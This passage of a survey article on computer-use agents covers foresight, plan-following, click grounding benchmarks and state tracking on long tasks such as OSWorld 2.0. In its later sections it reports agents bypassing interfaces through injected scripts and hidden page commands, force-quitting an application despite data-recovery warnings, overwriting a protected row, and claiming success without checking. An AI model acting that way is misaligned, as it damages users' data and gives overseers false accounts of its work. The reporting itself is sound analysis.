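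| Tutorial and real screenshots two steps ahead | 51.6% | 57.7% |

Showing agents the actual results of actions two steps ahead raised their scores by three or four points without a tutorial and by almost nothing with one. A tutorial often describes what each step should lead to, so it may already provide much of the same information. The agents also failed to use what they saw. In failed runs, the most common problem was misjudging whether the task was complete, followed by misjudging which of the possible outcomes represented progress. The judge often chose an action that had already failed, even when a screenshot showed that it would fail again.

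All the models in this experiment belonged to the Qwen family, and the researchers hadn't trained the judge to compare futures. Stronger models might make better use of the screenshots, but *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. Its agents could choose when to run a simulation, but many seldom did, even when it would have helped, and more capable models ran simulations less often. When agents did run them, their overconfident reasoning sometimes overrode the results.

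The 2024 view that agents can barely predict what a click will do is therefore out of date, at least for specialised world models. Systems now seem to be weaker at using predictions to choose better actions than at making them. For Carlsmith's condition, this matters more than how good the predictions are, because the condition requires a system to use its model of the world to select actions.

### Does the written plan steer the agent?

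A plan can be sensible, and come before the actions, without being what causes them.

The plan may be a recalled script. The web has many instructions for changing a delivery address, so a model can write "open your account, choose Addresses, edit, save" without knowing anything about the particular shop. Such a script can still guide an agent's actions. One could test whether a plan is only recalled by moving the address settings somewhere unusual, showing the model the new menu and seeing whether the plan changes.

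Some systems rely on scripts by design. CUA-Skill, which Chen and colleagues built for Windows, contains 478 ready-made procedures for programs such as Excel and File Explorer. At each step, a language model searches this library, chooses a procedure that suits the current screen and fills in details such as a file name. The software then executes the script, so the script determines the clicks. The model contributes to the plan by choosing the procedures and their order.

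The plan may instead be a rationalization. A model might press Save because forms usually end that way, and write a justification that has no influence on the choice. Writing the justification before the click wouldn't prove that it influenced the choice, since the model might have pressed Save whatever it had written.

Training can encourage after-the-fact explanations. In Plan-and-Act, GPT-4o wrote the example plans after seeing the finished runs, and another model wrote the reasoning for each action after being told the correct action. The planner and executor therefore learned to imitate explanations that had played no part in producing the original actions. When the finished system runs, however, the executor receives the plan before it acts, so the plan can affect what it does.

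To test whether a plan influences an agent's actions, researchers can change only the plan and see whether the actions change. Plan-and-Act comes close to this test. With the same untrained executor and plans that were not revised during the task, better planners raised success from 14.2% to 29.6%. Only the plans differed, so they must have influenced what the executor did. Adding replanning raised success to 44.2%, but this is weaker evidence because the replanning model also passed on information from new pages.

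Results from Nguyen and colleagues' tutorials support the same conclusion. Giving a tutorial only to the model that proposed actions raised success from 47.4% to 55.4% at the 50-step limit, while giving it only to the judge raised it to 47.9%. Written instructions seem to work mainly by changing which actions the agent considers.

But both experiments measured whether the agent succeeded, not whether it followed each step. An executor could ignore half of a plan and still benefit from the rest. The instructions also came from outside the model that proposed the actions. When a single model writes its own plan and then acts, the plan and the clicks could both come from the same learned patterns, without the plan causing the clicks. One could test this in the address task by replacing the model's plan with one that changes the address at checkout. If the agent still opens the account menu,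 the written plan isn't determining what it does.

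## Turning a stated step into the right click

An agent that follows its plan still has to click the right thing on the screen. In January 2024, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can read images, often described a sensible next step on a web page and then picked the wrong element. The best models now find even small buttons in professional software about nine times in ten. Sliders, unlabelled icons and screens that change before the click registers remain harder, or at least less well tested.

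### Three ways to find an element

In Zheng and colleagues' SeeAct system, GPT-4V looks at a screenshot and writes down what to do next. On a truck rental site, for example, it might write that the agent should move the cursor to the "Find Your Truck" button and click. The agent must then identify the element, the operation and any value to enter before the browser can act. Finding the element is the hard part, and the researchers tried three ways of doing it.

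The first was to have GPT-4V output the element's text and type, here "Find Your Truck" and "button", and then search the page's code for a match. If several elements matched, the model chose one. This method did worst. Many elements contain no text, and sometimes the words that identify an element belong to a neighbouring one. For instance, the box for a street name may be empty, with the word "Street" in a separate label beside it.

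Another method turned grounding into a multiple-choice question. A small ranking model selected the 50 most promising elements. GPT-4V then received their code in groups of 17 and selected one element or none from each group. This method worked best, but text isn't always enough to distinguish similar elements. In the address task, the shop may have two buttons whose code contains only the text "Edit", one for each address. The method also fails whenever the ranking model omits the right element from its 50.

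Zheng and colleagues also drew a box and a label around each candidate in the screenshot, much as in Set-of-Marks, and asked GPT-4V for the right label. Such labels had worked well on photographs, but web pages contain many more small, similar items. The researchers examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V described the right action but chose the wrong label. In 54% of them, the target had no label and the model made one up. In the other 46%, it recognised the target but failed to connect it with its label.

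The table shows how often each method got a step right on saved copies of websites. In the last row, people read GPT-4V's description and identified the element it referred to.

| How the system found the element | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search for its text and type | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Labels on the screenshot | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Multiple choice | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
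| A person identified it | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

People beat the best automatic method by 20 to 32 percentage points. But each column covers only 30 tasks, and a step counted as correct only if it matched a recorded solution, so some steps counted as errors were probably reasonable alternatives.

### What the human helpers contributed

Zheng and colleagues also ran 90 tasks on live websites, where any route to the goal counted. Text-only GPT-4, which read the page's code, completed 13.3% of them. SeeAct completed 37.8% with multiple-choice grounding and 51.1% when people identified the elements.

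Most of the difference between 13.3% and 51.1% came from using a model that could see the page, since SeeAct reached 37.8% without human help. Human grounding added the last 13.3 points, or 12 of the 90 tasks, and with so few tasks, chance could account for a good part of that gain.

SeeAct failed 56 of the 90 tasks on its own and still failed 44 when people found every element for it, so human grounding prevented about a fifth of its failures. Even in 2024, clicking the wrong element after making a good plan explained only some of the failures.

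Perfect grounding alone may have helped even less, because the helpers also removed other errors. If GPT-4V wrote "click the search button" on a page with two search buttons, a person would pick the sensible one and so clarify the model's vague instruction. The helpers also compensated for elements that the ranking model had dropped and sentences that the text processing had handled incorrectly.

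The 90 tasks may understate how much accurate clicking matters in longer jobs, because a person could do 72 of them in fewer than ten actions each. The advantage of human grounding grew on longer tasks, probably because one wrong click can make every later step fail.

### Models that learn to point

SeeAct chose from elements listed in the page's code. Many desktop programs provide no complete list of elements, so researchers trained models to look at a screenshot and give the position to click. One early model of this kind, CogAgent, got only 13% to 18% of steps right in Zheng and colleagues' test, although it had to decide what to do as well as where to click.

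Training a model to point takes a large number of examples, each with a screenshot, an instruction and the correct position. These are easy to collect from web pages, because the browser records where it draws each element. But web pages contain few spreadsheet cells, toolbars or sliders, and paying people to mark positions by hand is expensive.

In *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025) built Jedi, a collection of 4 million examples. They gathered icons from open-source projects and websites, and extracted more from the program files of Windows, macOS and Ubuntu software. For controls, a language model wrote variations on standard components, such as a slider for an air conditioner. A program then drew each one, so its exact position was known. For whole screens, the researchers exported designers' templates, which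 record where every element goes, and added screenshots of real applications.

They also created a test, OSWorld-G, with 564 instructions for screenshots of ordinary size. Seed1.5-VL, the best model they tested, scored 73.9% when it had to match text on the screen, but 47.0% on fine manipulation, such as placing the cursor between two characters. Models did even worse when the instruction named something that wasn't on the screen and they should have refused. Seed1.5-VL refused 18.5% of the time, and several models never did. If an agent mistakenly plans to open Firefox on a computer that doesn't have it, a model that always clicks something will click the wrong thing, and the agent will lose an early sign that it should replan.

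Some grounding failures come from gaps in knowledge of software. Xie, Deng and colleagues rewrote their instructions to require no such knowledge. For example, they replaced an instruction to open the filter for the search settings with one to click the funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. Scores generally rose. Whether a failure counts as bad planning or bad grounding can therefore depend on how detailed the planner's description is.

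Better grounding also helped agents finish whole tasks. GPT-4o alone completed 5.0% of the tasks in OSWorld. When it wrote each step as a sentence and Jedi-7B chose where on the screen to act, the pair completed 22.7% within 15 steps and 27.0% within 100. GPT-4o must have had workable steps for many tasks that it failed because it couldn't click in the right place. Jedi-7B later helped complete 51.0% when the stronger o3 did the planning, so GPT-4o's plans had probably become a serious limit as well, though the two tests were not identical.

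### Small targets and zooming

By 2025, several models scored around 90% on ScreenSpot-v2, a test with short instructions and fairly large targets. Their accuracy fell on smaller targets, which are common in professional software. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, made with people who had at least five years' experience of programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB. These experts took screenshots during their normal work, marked a target on each and wrote an instruction for it.

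The test has 1,581 instructions, and a click counts as correct if it falls inside the target. The target takes up 0.07% of the screenshot on average, compared with 2.01% in the original ScreenSpot. On a 2,560 by 1,440 pixel screen, 0.07% is a square about 51 pixels wide. The best model at release, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%.

Small targets are especially hard to click when the harness shrinks the screenshot, even if it converts the coordinates correctly. Suppose a 3,840 by 2,160 screen has a close button 16 pixels wide, spanning 3,600 to 3,616 pixels from the left edge. The harness shrinks the screenshot by a factor of three, to 1,280 by 720, so the button is only about 5 pixels wide in the picture, with its centre at 1,202.7. The model answers 1,206, a little over 3 pixels too far to the right. The harness multiplies by three and clicks at 3,618, which is 2 pixels past the button's edge.

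If the model aims for the centre, the click lands on the button only when

$$s \times d < \frac{w}{2}$$

where *s* is the factor by which the harness shrinks the screenshot, *d* is the model's error in the picture and *w* is the button's width on the real screen. In this example, *d* has to be less than 16 / (2 × 3), or about 2.7 pixels.

Zooming in relaxes this limit. If the harness sends only the 1,280 by 720 screen pixels around the model's first guess, it doesn't have to shrink the image, so *s* is 1 and the model can be off by almost 8 pixels. The same error of about 3 pixels would hit the button.

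Zooming produced the first large improvement on ScreenSpot-Pro. *MHVF* (2026), which collects published results, gives 40.2% for OS-Atlas-7B when the model was run a second time on a crop around its first answer. Li and colleagues reached 48.1% with ScreenSeekeR, in which GPT-4o identifies the panels or menus likely to contain the target and OS-Atlas-7B searches them. Neither method required further training.

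Since then, scores have risen mainly because the models have improved.

| Reported | System | Zooming or other image tools | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | No | 18.9% |
| Early 2025 | ScreenSeekeR | Yes | 48.1% |
| May 2025 | Jedi-7B | No | 39.5% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 83.1% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | 92.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 76.9% |
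| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | No | 92.7% |
| November 2026 | GroundCascade | Yes | 85.3% |

The two Claude scores come from *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card. *Section 6* of the notes lists the tools as image cropping and Python image-processing libraries. OpenAI published the two GPT scores and a score of 87.3% for Claude Fable 5, which it measured on a version of that model with fewer safeguards.

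*GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) reports that its system leads the official leaderboard and that the next entry has 82.7%. The companies behind GPT-6 Astra and Mythos Preview reported the higher figures for those systems themselves.

GroundCascade combines existing models without training them further. One model locates the target in the full screenshot, then again in a crop half as wide and half as high. If the two predictions differ by no more than 1% of the screen's width and height, the system accepts the second. Otherwise it runs another model the same way and checks whether the two models agree. If they don't, the system makes a final attempt on a crop that includes all the earlier predictions.

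With the main model alone, zooming raised the score from 73.7% to 82.7%. It corrected 184 wrong clicks but made 42 right ones wrong. Cropping can cause errors because it may cut off the toolbar or panel needed to distinguish two similar icons.

Comparing the two answers also gives some warning of an error before the agent clicks. The first model's answers were wrong 9.8% of the time when they agreed and 40.3% of the time when they disagreed. But this check misses errors that the model repeats. In about half of the full system's remaining errors, the first model had pointed to nearly the same wrong place twice.

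### Icons, sliders and moving targets

Overall scores on ScreenSpot-Pro hide large differences between kinds of target. Text is much easier to find than icons, which make up a little over a third of the test. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) describes a method for guiding where a model zooms. With the open model Qwen3-VL, the method raised accuracy on icons in office software from 35.8% to 67.9%, but in computer-aided design programs only from 14.1% to 40.6%. An icon in a design program may stand for an operation that most people have never heard of, so zooming in solves only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% overall, so it must do far better than this on icons, but OpenAI's launch page doesn't give separate results for them.

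Scores are also lower on UI-Vision, another test on desktop software, where some instructions describe an element by its function or its position relative to others. GroundCascade scored 72.2%, compared with 25.5% for the best model that Xie, Deng and colleagues tested in May 2025.

Sliders require a different kind of precision. On a volume slider 300 pixels long that runs from 0 to 100, each setting takes up only 3 pixels. To set the volume to 40, the agent has to recognise the slider and work out that the handle belongs 120 pixels from its left end. A click anywhere on the slider would pass an ordinary grounding test, but nearly all of those clicks would set the wrong volume.

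*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested these two abilities separately, with 2,209 screenshots from phones, websites and desktop programs. Each instruction asked for an exact result, such as a slider value, a date or a colour. The model had to give one point to locate the control and another to show where it would act. The best model, UGround-7B, found the control 53.0% of the time but reached the exact setting only 22.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 24.8% and 4.3%. The drop was largest on continuous controls, such as sliders and the seek bars of video players, and much smaller on steppers, whose plus and minus buttons change a value one unit at a time.

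The researchers then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash two kinds of hint, which the same model had generated in a separate step. A written description of the target made almost no difference, but a box drawn around the place to act raised its score from 17.6% to 26.1% on phone screens and from 0.7% to 13.1% on desktop screens. Better descriptions did help on OSWorld-G. One likely reason for the difference is that researchers wrote those descriptions, while Gemini received only its own. Another is that many OSWorld-G errors came from not knowing which element the instruction meant, while in FineState-Bench the models often found the right control but missed the part they needed to act on.

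These numbers are weak evidence of how often today's leading agents get a setting right. The newest models in the test date from 2025, and several were small. Each model also had only one attempt at a still picture. A real agent can drag the handle, look at the result and adjust it, or avoid the slider by typing a number or pressing an arrow key. These workarounds depend on the agent checking the result, so checking matters more when its aim is poor.

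Still pictures also leave out the delay between looking and clicking. A banner may load after the agent takes a screenshot and push the Save button 60 pixels down the page. A click aimed correctly from the screenshot will then land on whatever has taken the button's place. Anthropic notes that Claude often sends several actions together, which increases the risk because the later clicks may rely on a screenshot taken before the first one. In the address task, the agent might open the list of countries and then try to click a Save button that the list now covers.

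Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent take a new screenshot after any action that could change the layout. On web pages, the agent can often click an element by its reference, and the browser will find it even if it has moved. *GlassGround* (2026) lists recent benchmarks in which other windows cover part of the screen, the layout changes, or the target appears only after the agent interacts with the program. It is still unclear how often leading agents miss their target because something moved.

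### Do leading models still plan well and click badly?

Good evidence supported the 2024 diagnosis. SeeAct completed more tasks when people did the grounding, and GPT-4o's success rate on OSWorld more than quadrupled when Jedi did it, because the models often produced a correct next step but failed to carry it out.

This is much less true of GPT-6 Astra, which finds 92.7% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, a test that researchers designed to be hard. It probably does better in everyday use. Xie, Deng and colleagues criticised the test for using extreme screen resolutions that most people rarely encounter, and everyday pages such as delivery address forms have larger buttons than AutoCAD.

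The length of successful runs also suggests that agents either click more accurately than this or recover from their mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a median of 64 actions in its successful runs on ClawBench. If every action had a 92.7% chance of hitting its target, and the agent could never repair a miss, the chance of getting through 64 actions would be

$$0.927^{64} \approx 0.008$$

or less than 1%. The model actually completed a third of the tasks.

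But ScreenSpot-Pro is easier than real use in one way. Its reviewers removed any instruction that could refer to more than one place and made sure that every target was visible without opening a menu. During a task, an agent has to produce its own description of the target, which may be vague or refer to something on another screen. A high score shows that a model can find a clearly described target, but not that it will always pick the right one of two Edit buttons.

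*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which breaks long desktop tasks into subgoals, still lists mistaken clicks among the failures of current models. The old diagnosis also remains a better fit for smaller models, which developers may prefer because they are cheaper or can run on their own machines. Without zooming, Qwen3-VL finds only 54.8% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, so an agent that relies on it for professional software could plan well and still miss nearly half of the buttons it needs.

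## Tracking state, checking results and changing course

An agent that clicks accurately can still fail because information it needs is missing, forgotten or out of date. Now that the best models do click accurately, several research groups blame this for most of the problems on long tasks. *MementoGUI* (2026), for example, argues that the bottleneck has shifted from perception to tracking state across steps. The most detailed evidence comes from OSWorld 2.0, which supports much of this view but also suggests that agents still often misread the screen.

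### What one screenshot leaves out

Suppose the agent in the address task sees a page with the message "Your changes have been saved". The page doesn't show which address changed, so the agent has to remember which form it filled in. The instruction to leave the billing address alone isn't on the page either. If somebody has since edited the account from another device, the page may be out of date.

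A partially observable Markov decision process describes this situation with two rules:

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim O(s_t)$$

Here *s* is the full state of the computer and the websites, while *a* and *o* are the agent's action and observation, as before. *T* determines how an action changes the state, and *O* determines how much of the state appears on screen. Two different states can look identical. For example, an account may show the same message whether or not the agent has accidentally overwritten its billing address.

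The agent therefore needs a memory, *m*, which it updates after every action:

$$m_{t+1} = f(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026), a position paper that applies control theory to AI agents, uses almost the same rule. The ideal memory would hold a probability for every possible state, but agents built on language models keep text and old screenshots instead. If an update to this memory drops a fact, the agent has to look for it again before using it.

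Careful bookkeeping isn't enough to track state, because the agent's actions aren't the only source of change. Other people send emails and edit documents, so *T* also has to cover events that the agent didn't cause. A record that was accurate at step 100 may be wrong at step 200 even if the agent has made no mistake.

Besides the user's constraints and a record of progress, the agent needs to store the facts it has found, preferably with the source of each in case two sources disagree. It also needs to record unresolved doubts, which are easy to lose. For example, if it isn't sure that pressing Save worked, it has to remember this until it can check.

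### A benchmark full of scattered information

This kind of bookkeeping is central to *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark of 108 tasks released in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own work. Two people then completed each task to check that it was possible and that the scoring was sensible.

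The researchers set up 31 websites, many of them imitations of real email, banking and team chat services, and filled them with consistent records. Nearly two-thirds of the tasks require at least two applications or services. In ten tasks, new emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it should do. Agents can question a simulated user, a language model given only limited facts about the task. Six tasks require the agent to notice that something is missing or wrong and ask about it.

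Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the first results, with 20.6% strict and 54.8% partial completion, at about $72 a task. GPT-5.5 reached 13.0% and 49.5% at about a third of the cost. The failures described below come from models of this generation and may be less common in newer models, which complete many more of the tasks.

Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, about 17% of those that take 90 to 137 minutes, and none of the 17 longest. The decline could come from agents losing track of the task's state, but it could also come from other errors, because a longer task gives an agent more opportunities for every kind.

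### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the agent has to claim back the costs of attending the NeurIPS conference and giving a talk at Stanford. The expenses policy is already open, the receipts are in the user's email, and the user suggests checking the charges against a bank account and taking personal details from an earlier claim. The table shows the main stages of one run.

| Step | What the agent does | What it has to remember |
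| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | Reads the expenses policy | The account code for each type of expense; the rules for attachments |
| 97–102 | Opens two Airbnb receipts | The totals, $1,230.62 and $2,353.99 |
| 139 | Opens an earlier expense report | The employee number and cost centre |
| 249 | Filters the bank account for travel | Which charges match the receipts |
| 274 | Runs a script that creates three attachments | Which evidence belongs in each one |
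| 290 | Begins the claim form | Nearly everything above |
| 492 | Submits the claim | Whether the form follows the policy |

None of these steps is very difficult on its own. The second receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38 before the total, so the agent has to pick the right figure. The employee number isn't in the instructions or in any email. The agent reads the policy at step 9 but doesn't start filling in the form until step 290, after going through the user's email, bank account and old reports.

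The run earned a partial score of 0.76. The agent planned the job sensibly and submitted a claim with five expense lines, but it made small errors in the location for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. Wrong clicks don't seem to explain these errors. The agent may have forgotten details it had read or misunderstood the policy, and the published account doesn't show which.

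An agent that remembers everything can still fail this task if it misses an update. In a September 2026 talk about *OSWorld 2.0*, its lead author, Mengqi Yuan, explained that an email arrives partway through with a changed number. The step-by-step account doesn't show how this run dealt with this, but suppose the email changes one of the amounts just after step 274. By then, the agent has already matched the old amount to a bank charge and put it in an attachment. Its plan to enter the amounts it had checked was sound at the time, but following it now would produce a wrong claim. To recover, the agent must notice the email, work out which earlier steps depended on the old number and redo them.

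Yuan also said that agents often get a difficult part of a task right but then enter a simple number incorrectly, because they read the number near the beginning and have lost it by step 300.

### Is hidden state really the hardest part?

An agent can score low on a task for reasons unrelated to the challenge the task was meant to test. *OSWorld 2.0* tags every task with one or more of ten challenges and examines runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3. It labels a challenge "Handled" if the agent reached it and dealt with it, "Blocked" if the agent reached it and failed because of it, and "Untested" if the agent never reached it, failed for an unrelated reason or found a way around it. In one task, GPT-5.5 was supposed to play a fast-moving browser game. It passed by inserting a script that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys, so the paper labels the timing challenge "Untested".

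From these runs, they concluded that agents are weakest at recovering and maintaining hidden state. This covers four of the ten challenges: inferring facts the instructions leave out, keeping track of many items, resolving conflicts between sources, and noticing changes made during the task. They also described these as the lowest-scoring challenges, but their table of average partial scores doesn't show that.

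| Challenge | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inferring unstated facts | 43 | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| Tracking many items | 43 | 52.5% | 50.6% |
| Resolving conflicting information | 39 | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| Changes during the task | 10 | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Combining several sources | 46 | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| Visual and spatial precision | 45 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Editing images, audio, video or 3D models | 30 | 44.0% | 47.0% |
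| Following a tutorial | 22 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| Moving interfaces | 6 | 36.1% | 57.8% |
| Asking the user | 6 | 52.0% | 43.1% |

Both models did about as well on the four hidden-state challenges as on the others. The researchers warn that these raw scores are hard to interpret, since one task can have several tags and an agent may lose points for reasons unrelated to any of them. That is a good reason to prefer the labels, though they depend on somebody's judgement of why a run failed. Hidden state clearly stops agents often, but there is much weaker evidence that it is harder than, say, following a video tutorial.

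*OSWorld 2.0* also reports that most agent failures don't come from a lack of basic clicking or coding skills. This is plausible for the two strongest models it examined, but a separate analysis of the same runs complicates the claim. In that analysis, GPT-5.5 labelled the behaviour in each run and people checked the labels. Trouble reading or using the visible interface appeared in 20% of GPT-5.5's runs, 46% of Claude Opus 4.7's, 53% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 61% of MiniMax M3's. GPT-5.5 also avoided much of the interface by writing code. The category is broad and includes misreading which item the program has selected, and the trouble didn't always cause the failure. But an agent that misreads the screen will put false information in its memory, so poor perception and poor state tracking can be hard to separate.

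Perception also appears to limit agents on some tasks that are easy for people. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents, meaning that the average partial score was below 30%. The researchers attribute this largely to moving interfaces and the need to visually inspect pictures or video.

The analysis of effort provides better evidence that agents neglect their own mistakes. Verification took up about 10% of the activity in the runs, but recovery and repair together took up less than 7% for every model, which is low given that most of the runs ended with something wrong. GPT-5.5 fully completed just 14 tasks in its 108 runs. It reached a step or time limit in only one run, and in nearly all the runs where it fell short, it stopped because it decided that it had finished.

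### Stale beliefs, missed checks and failures to replan

In another OSWorld 2.0 task, different mistakes can produce the same wrong result. An accountant asks the agent to fill in a purchase order form according to rules a manager posted in a chat channel. While the agent is reading staff requests, the manager makes an exception for a camera. A later message raises the hardware spending limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier.

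The final form may show that the agent wrongly rejected a $1,500 laptop. To find out why, one has to read the trajectory.

| Failure | What happened | What the trajectory shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stale belief | The agent still thinks that the limit is $1,000 | It never opens the new message, and its reasoning mentions the old limit |
| Missed check | The agent approves the laptop, but the form doesn't save the change | It reports success without looking at the saved form |
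| Failure to replan | The agent reads about the new limit but doesn't reconsider requests it has already rejected | It mentions the new limit, then continues with the remaining requests |

The remedies also differ. An agent with a stale belief needs to look for new information, while one that missed a check needs to look at the result of its work. An agent that fails to replan already has the information and needs to work out which earlier decisions it affects. Wang and colleagues describe a closely related problem, "feedback blindness," in which a model repeats its previous plan without accounting for what it has just learned.

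In the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 kept the form's structure intact but missed an approval that arrived late. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone, an error it might have caught by opening the form. MiniMax M3 found some of the late corrections but still missed the approval and changed the protected row. The researchers note that agents often failed to fully repair an early decision about an order after later evidence arrived.

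If an agent never mentions a notification about a form error in the corner of a screenshot, it may have missed the notification, or seen it and treated it as unimportant. One could test this by copying the notification into the agent's context as text. If the agent then corrects the form, it had missed the notification; otherwise, the problem is replanning.

Some of an agent's beliefs about the screen become outdated within seconds. On a hotel booking site, a promotional pop-up moves around while the agent decides where to click, so the agent clicks where the close button used to be. In one run, the agent noted that the pop-up kept reappearing but couldn't reliably close it. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the pop-up keeps moving in the meantime.

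Agents can also do this kind of work well. In one task, a student visa applicant must show $18,000 in funds, but the bank certificate shows only $12,000. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall and asked the user for a new certificate. The published account of the task describes an agent completing all nine questionnaires and stopping at step 283, before the final signature, to ask. When the new certificate arrived, the agent flagged as suspicious that its account number and dates were identical to those on the old one. Weaker agents submitted the application without asking.

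Agents also readily change course when something visibly blocks them, sometimes too readily. When GPT-5.5 couldn't close the moving pop-up, it searched the booking site's code for hidden commands, used them to select the room, and received full marks. Another agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in ways like these in 27 of 108 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 45. These agents can evidently replan, but they do so more readily when they meet an obstacle on the screen than when they have entered a wrong figure 200 steps earlier, perhaps because nothing on the screen draws attention to the figure.

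### Keeping a better record

A summary of the agent's earlier steps can omit a price or name that a later step needs. A full history can make useful facts harder to find among irrelevant ones, even when it fits in the model's context window. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents often kept important details only in their own condensed reasoning, where they could disappear before the agent needed them.

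*AndroTMem* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives simple examples of both problems. In one task, the agent had to send a friend the title of a video. With the full history, it typed nothing in the message box, and with a summary it typed only part of the title. In another task, a pair of earphones cost 1,249 on one shopping app and 1,329 on the other. The agent was looking at the more expensive offer when it had to choose, and it added that one to the cart.

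Shi and colleagues instead use a set of short, linked records. Each record contains a fact or a completed step, the evidence for it and its links to other records. For example, the conclusion about which app is cheaper is linked to both prices. Before acting, the agent retrieves the records that seem relevant. Afterwards, it adds new records and corrects or removes old ones. The model writes these records itself, as it does the summaries.

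They compared the three kinds of memory on a benchmark of 1,069 phone tasks, which average 32 steps and depend heavily on earlier results. These are the completion rates for some of the models.

| Model | Full history | Summary | Linked records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 11.5% | 17.1% | 23.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 34.6% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 40.8% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.2% | 56.4% | 65.1% |

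Only the form of the memory changed, so this is good evidence that models often have the information they need but fail to use it because of how the harness presents it. It is weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that memory failures, rather than errors of perception or action, are the main reason agents do worse on longer tasks. The tasks were designed to require memory, so memory was bound to matter more than it does in ordinary use. Even with linked records, Gemini 3 Flash failed about a third of the tasks.

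Agents can do much better with a long, untidy history than with a very short one. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) reports that a phone agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 51.6% of its tasks when it kept the whole multi-turn conversation, compared with 32.8% when it handled each step as a single turn.

An agent may need to track what it has already done with a value as well as the value itself. In *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider tasks such as copying a list of expenses from one app to another. An agent that remembers every expense can still enter one twice or skip one. Their system therefore keeps a checklist that marks each item as remaining, finished or skipped, and it stores the user's constraints separately. The model receives the checklist before every action and returns an updated version with its next move.

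A small model trained to use this checklist completed 76.6% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, compared with 47.6% before training. Most of the improvement can't be credited to the checklist alone, because the model also learned from more than 21,000 steps of successful runs. A version with the same checklist and ordinary reinforcement learning reached 74.8%, so teaching the model when the checklist was worth using added only 1.8 points, or about two tasks. It also cut the share of tasks in which the model used the checklist from 46% to 32%.

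A checklist is of limited use if the agent can't decide which items belong on it. Liu and colleagues also tested whether agents act on every item they should and leave similar items alone. A system that used GPT-5.2 for planning and a separate model for grounding completed 18.8% of the 32 tasks in the easiest set. In the hardest set, which had about three misleading items for every correct one, it completed only one of 32 tasks (3.1%), the same as the small model with the checklist.

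The discussion so far concerns memory within a single task. *MemU-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can use a person's earlier sessions to interpret a vague request, and finds that every agent tested failed without that history.

### Checking before acting

Some agents never collect the information they need. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The agent doesn't check the shopping cart, which already contains three other items, so it orders those too.

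Jiang and colleagues describe two ways an agent can lack a sound basis for an action that changes something, such as placing an order. Information is "incomplete" if the agent has not yet obtained what it needs, and "overlooked" if the agent has received it but acts against it. In 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on AppWorld, where agents use everyday apps by writing code, 11 failures involved incomplete information and 10 involved overlooked information. In one of these failures, the agent had to delete a payment card everywhere, but deleted it in one app and assumed that no other app stored it. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, 8 of 30 failures involved incomplete information and 20 involved overlooked information.

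Neither test uses a graphical interface, and the samples are small, so these proportions may not apply to computer-use agents. But both mistakes could also happen on a screen. In the address task, the agent might press Save without scrolling down to a ticked box that also changes the billing address, or it might read the text beside the box and press Save anyway.

ACCORD pauses the agent before every action that would change something. A second agent searches the history for relevant facts, gathers more with read-only commands if necessary, and then approves or rejects the action. If it rejects the action, the first agent receives the conflicting evidence, but not the second agent's opinion, and tries again. ACCORD also adds an instruction to explore before acting. On AppWorld's harder tasks, ACCORD raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0% to 62.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by 10.8 points,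 so the method also helps a stronger model.

When GPT-5-mini reviewed and revised each proposed action without this search for evidence, its success rate on AppWorld's normal tasks fell from 63.7% to 60.1%. An agent with an outdated belief will probably rely on that belief when it checks its work. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend, on theoretical grounds, that agents treat their beliefs about a system as hypotheses and test them with quick, harmless actions before doing anything important.

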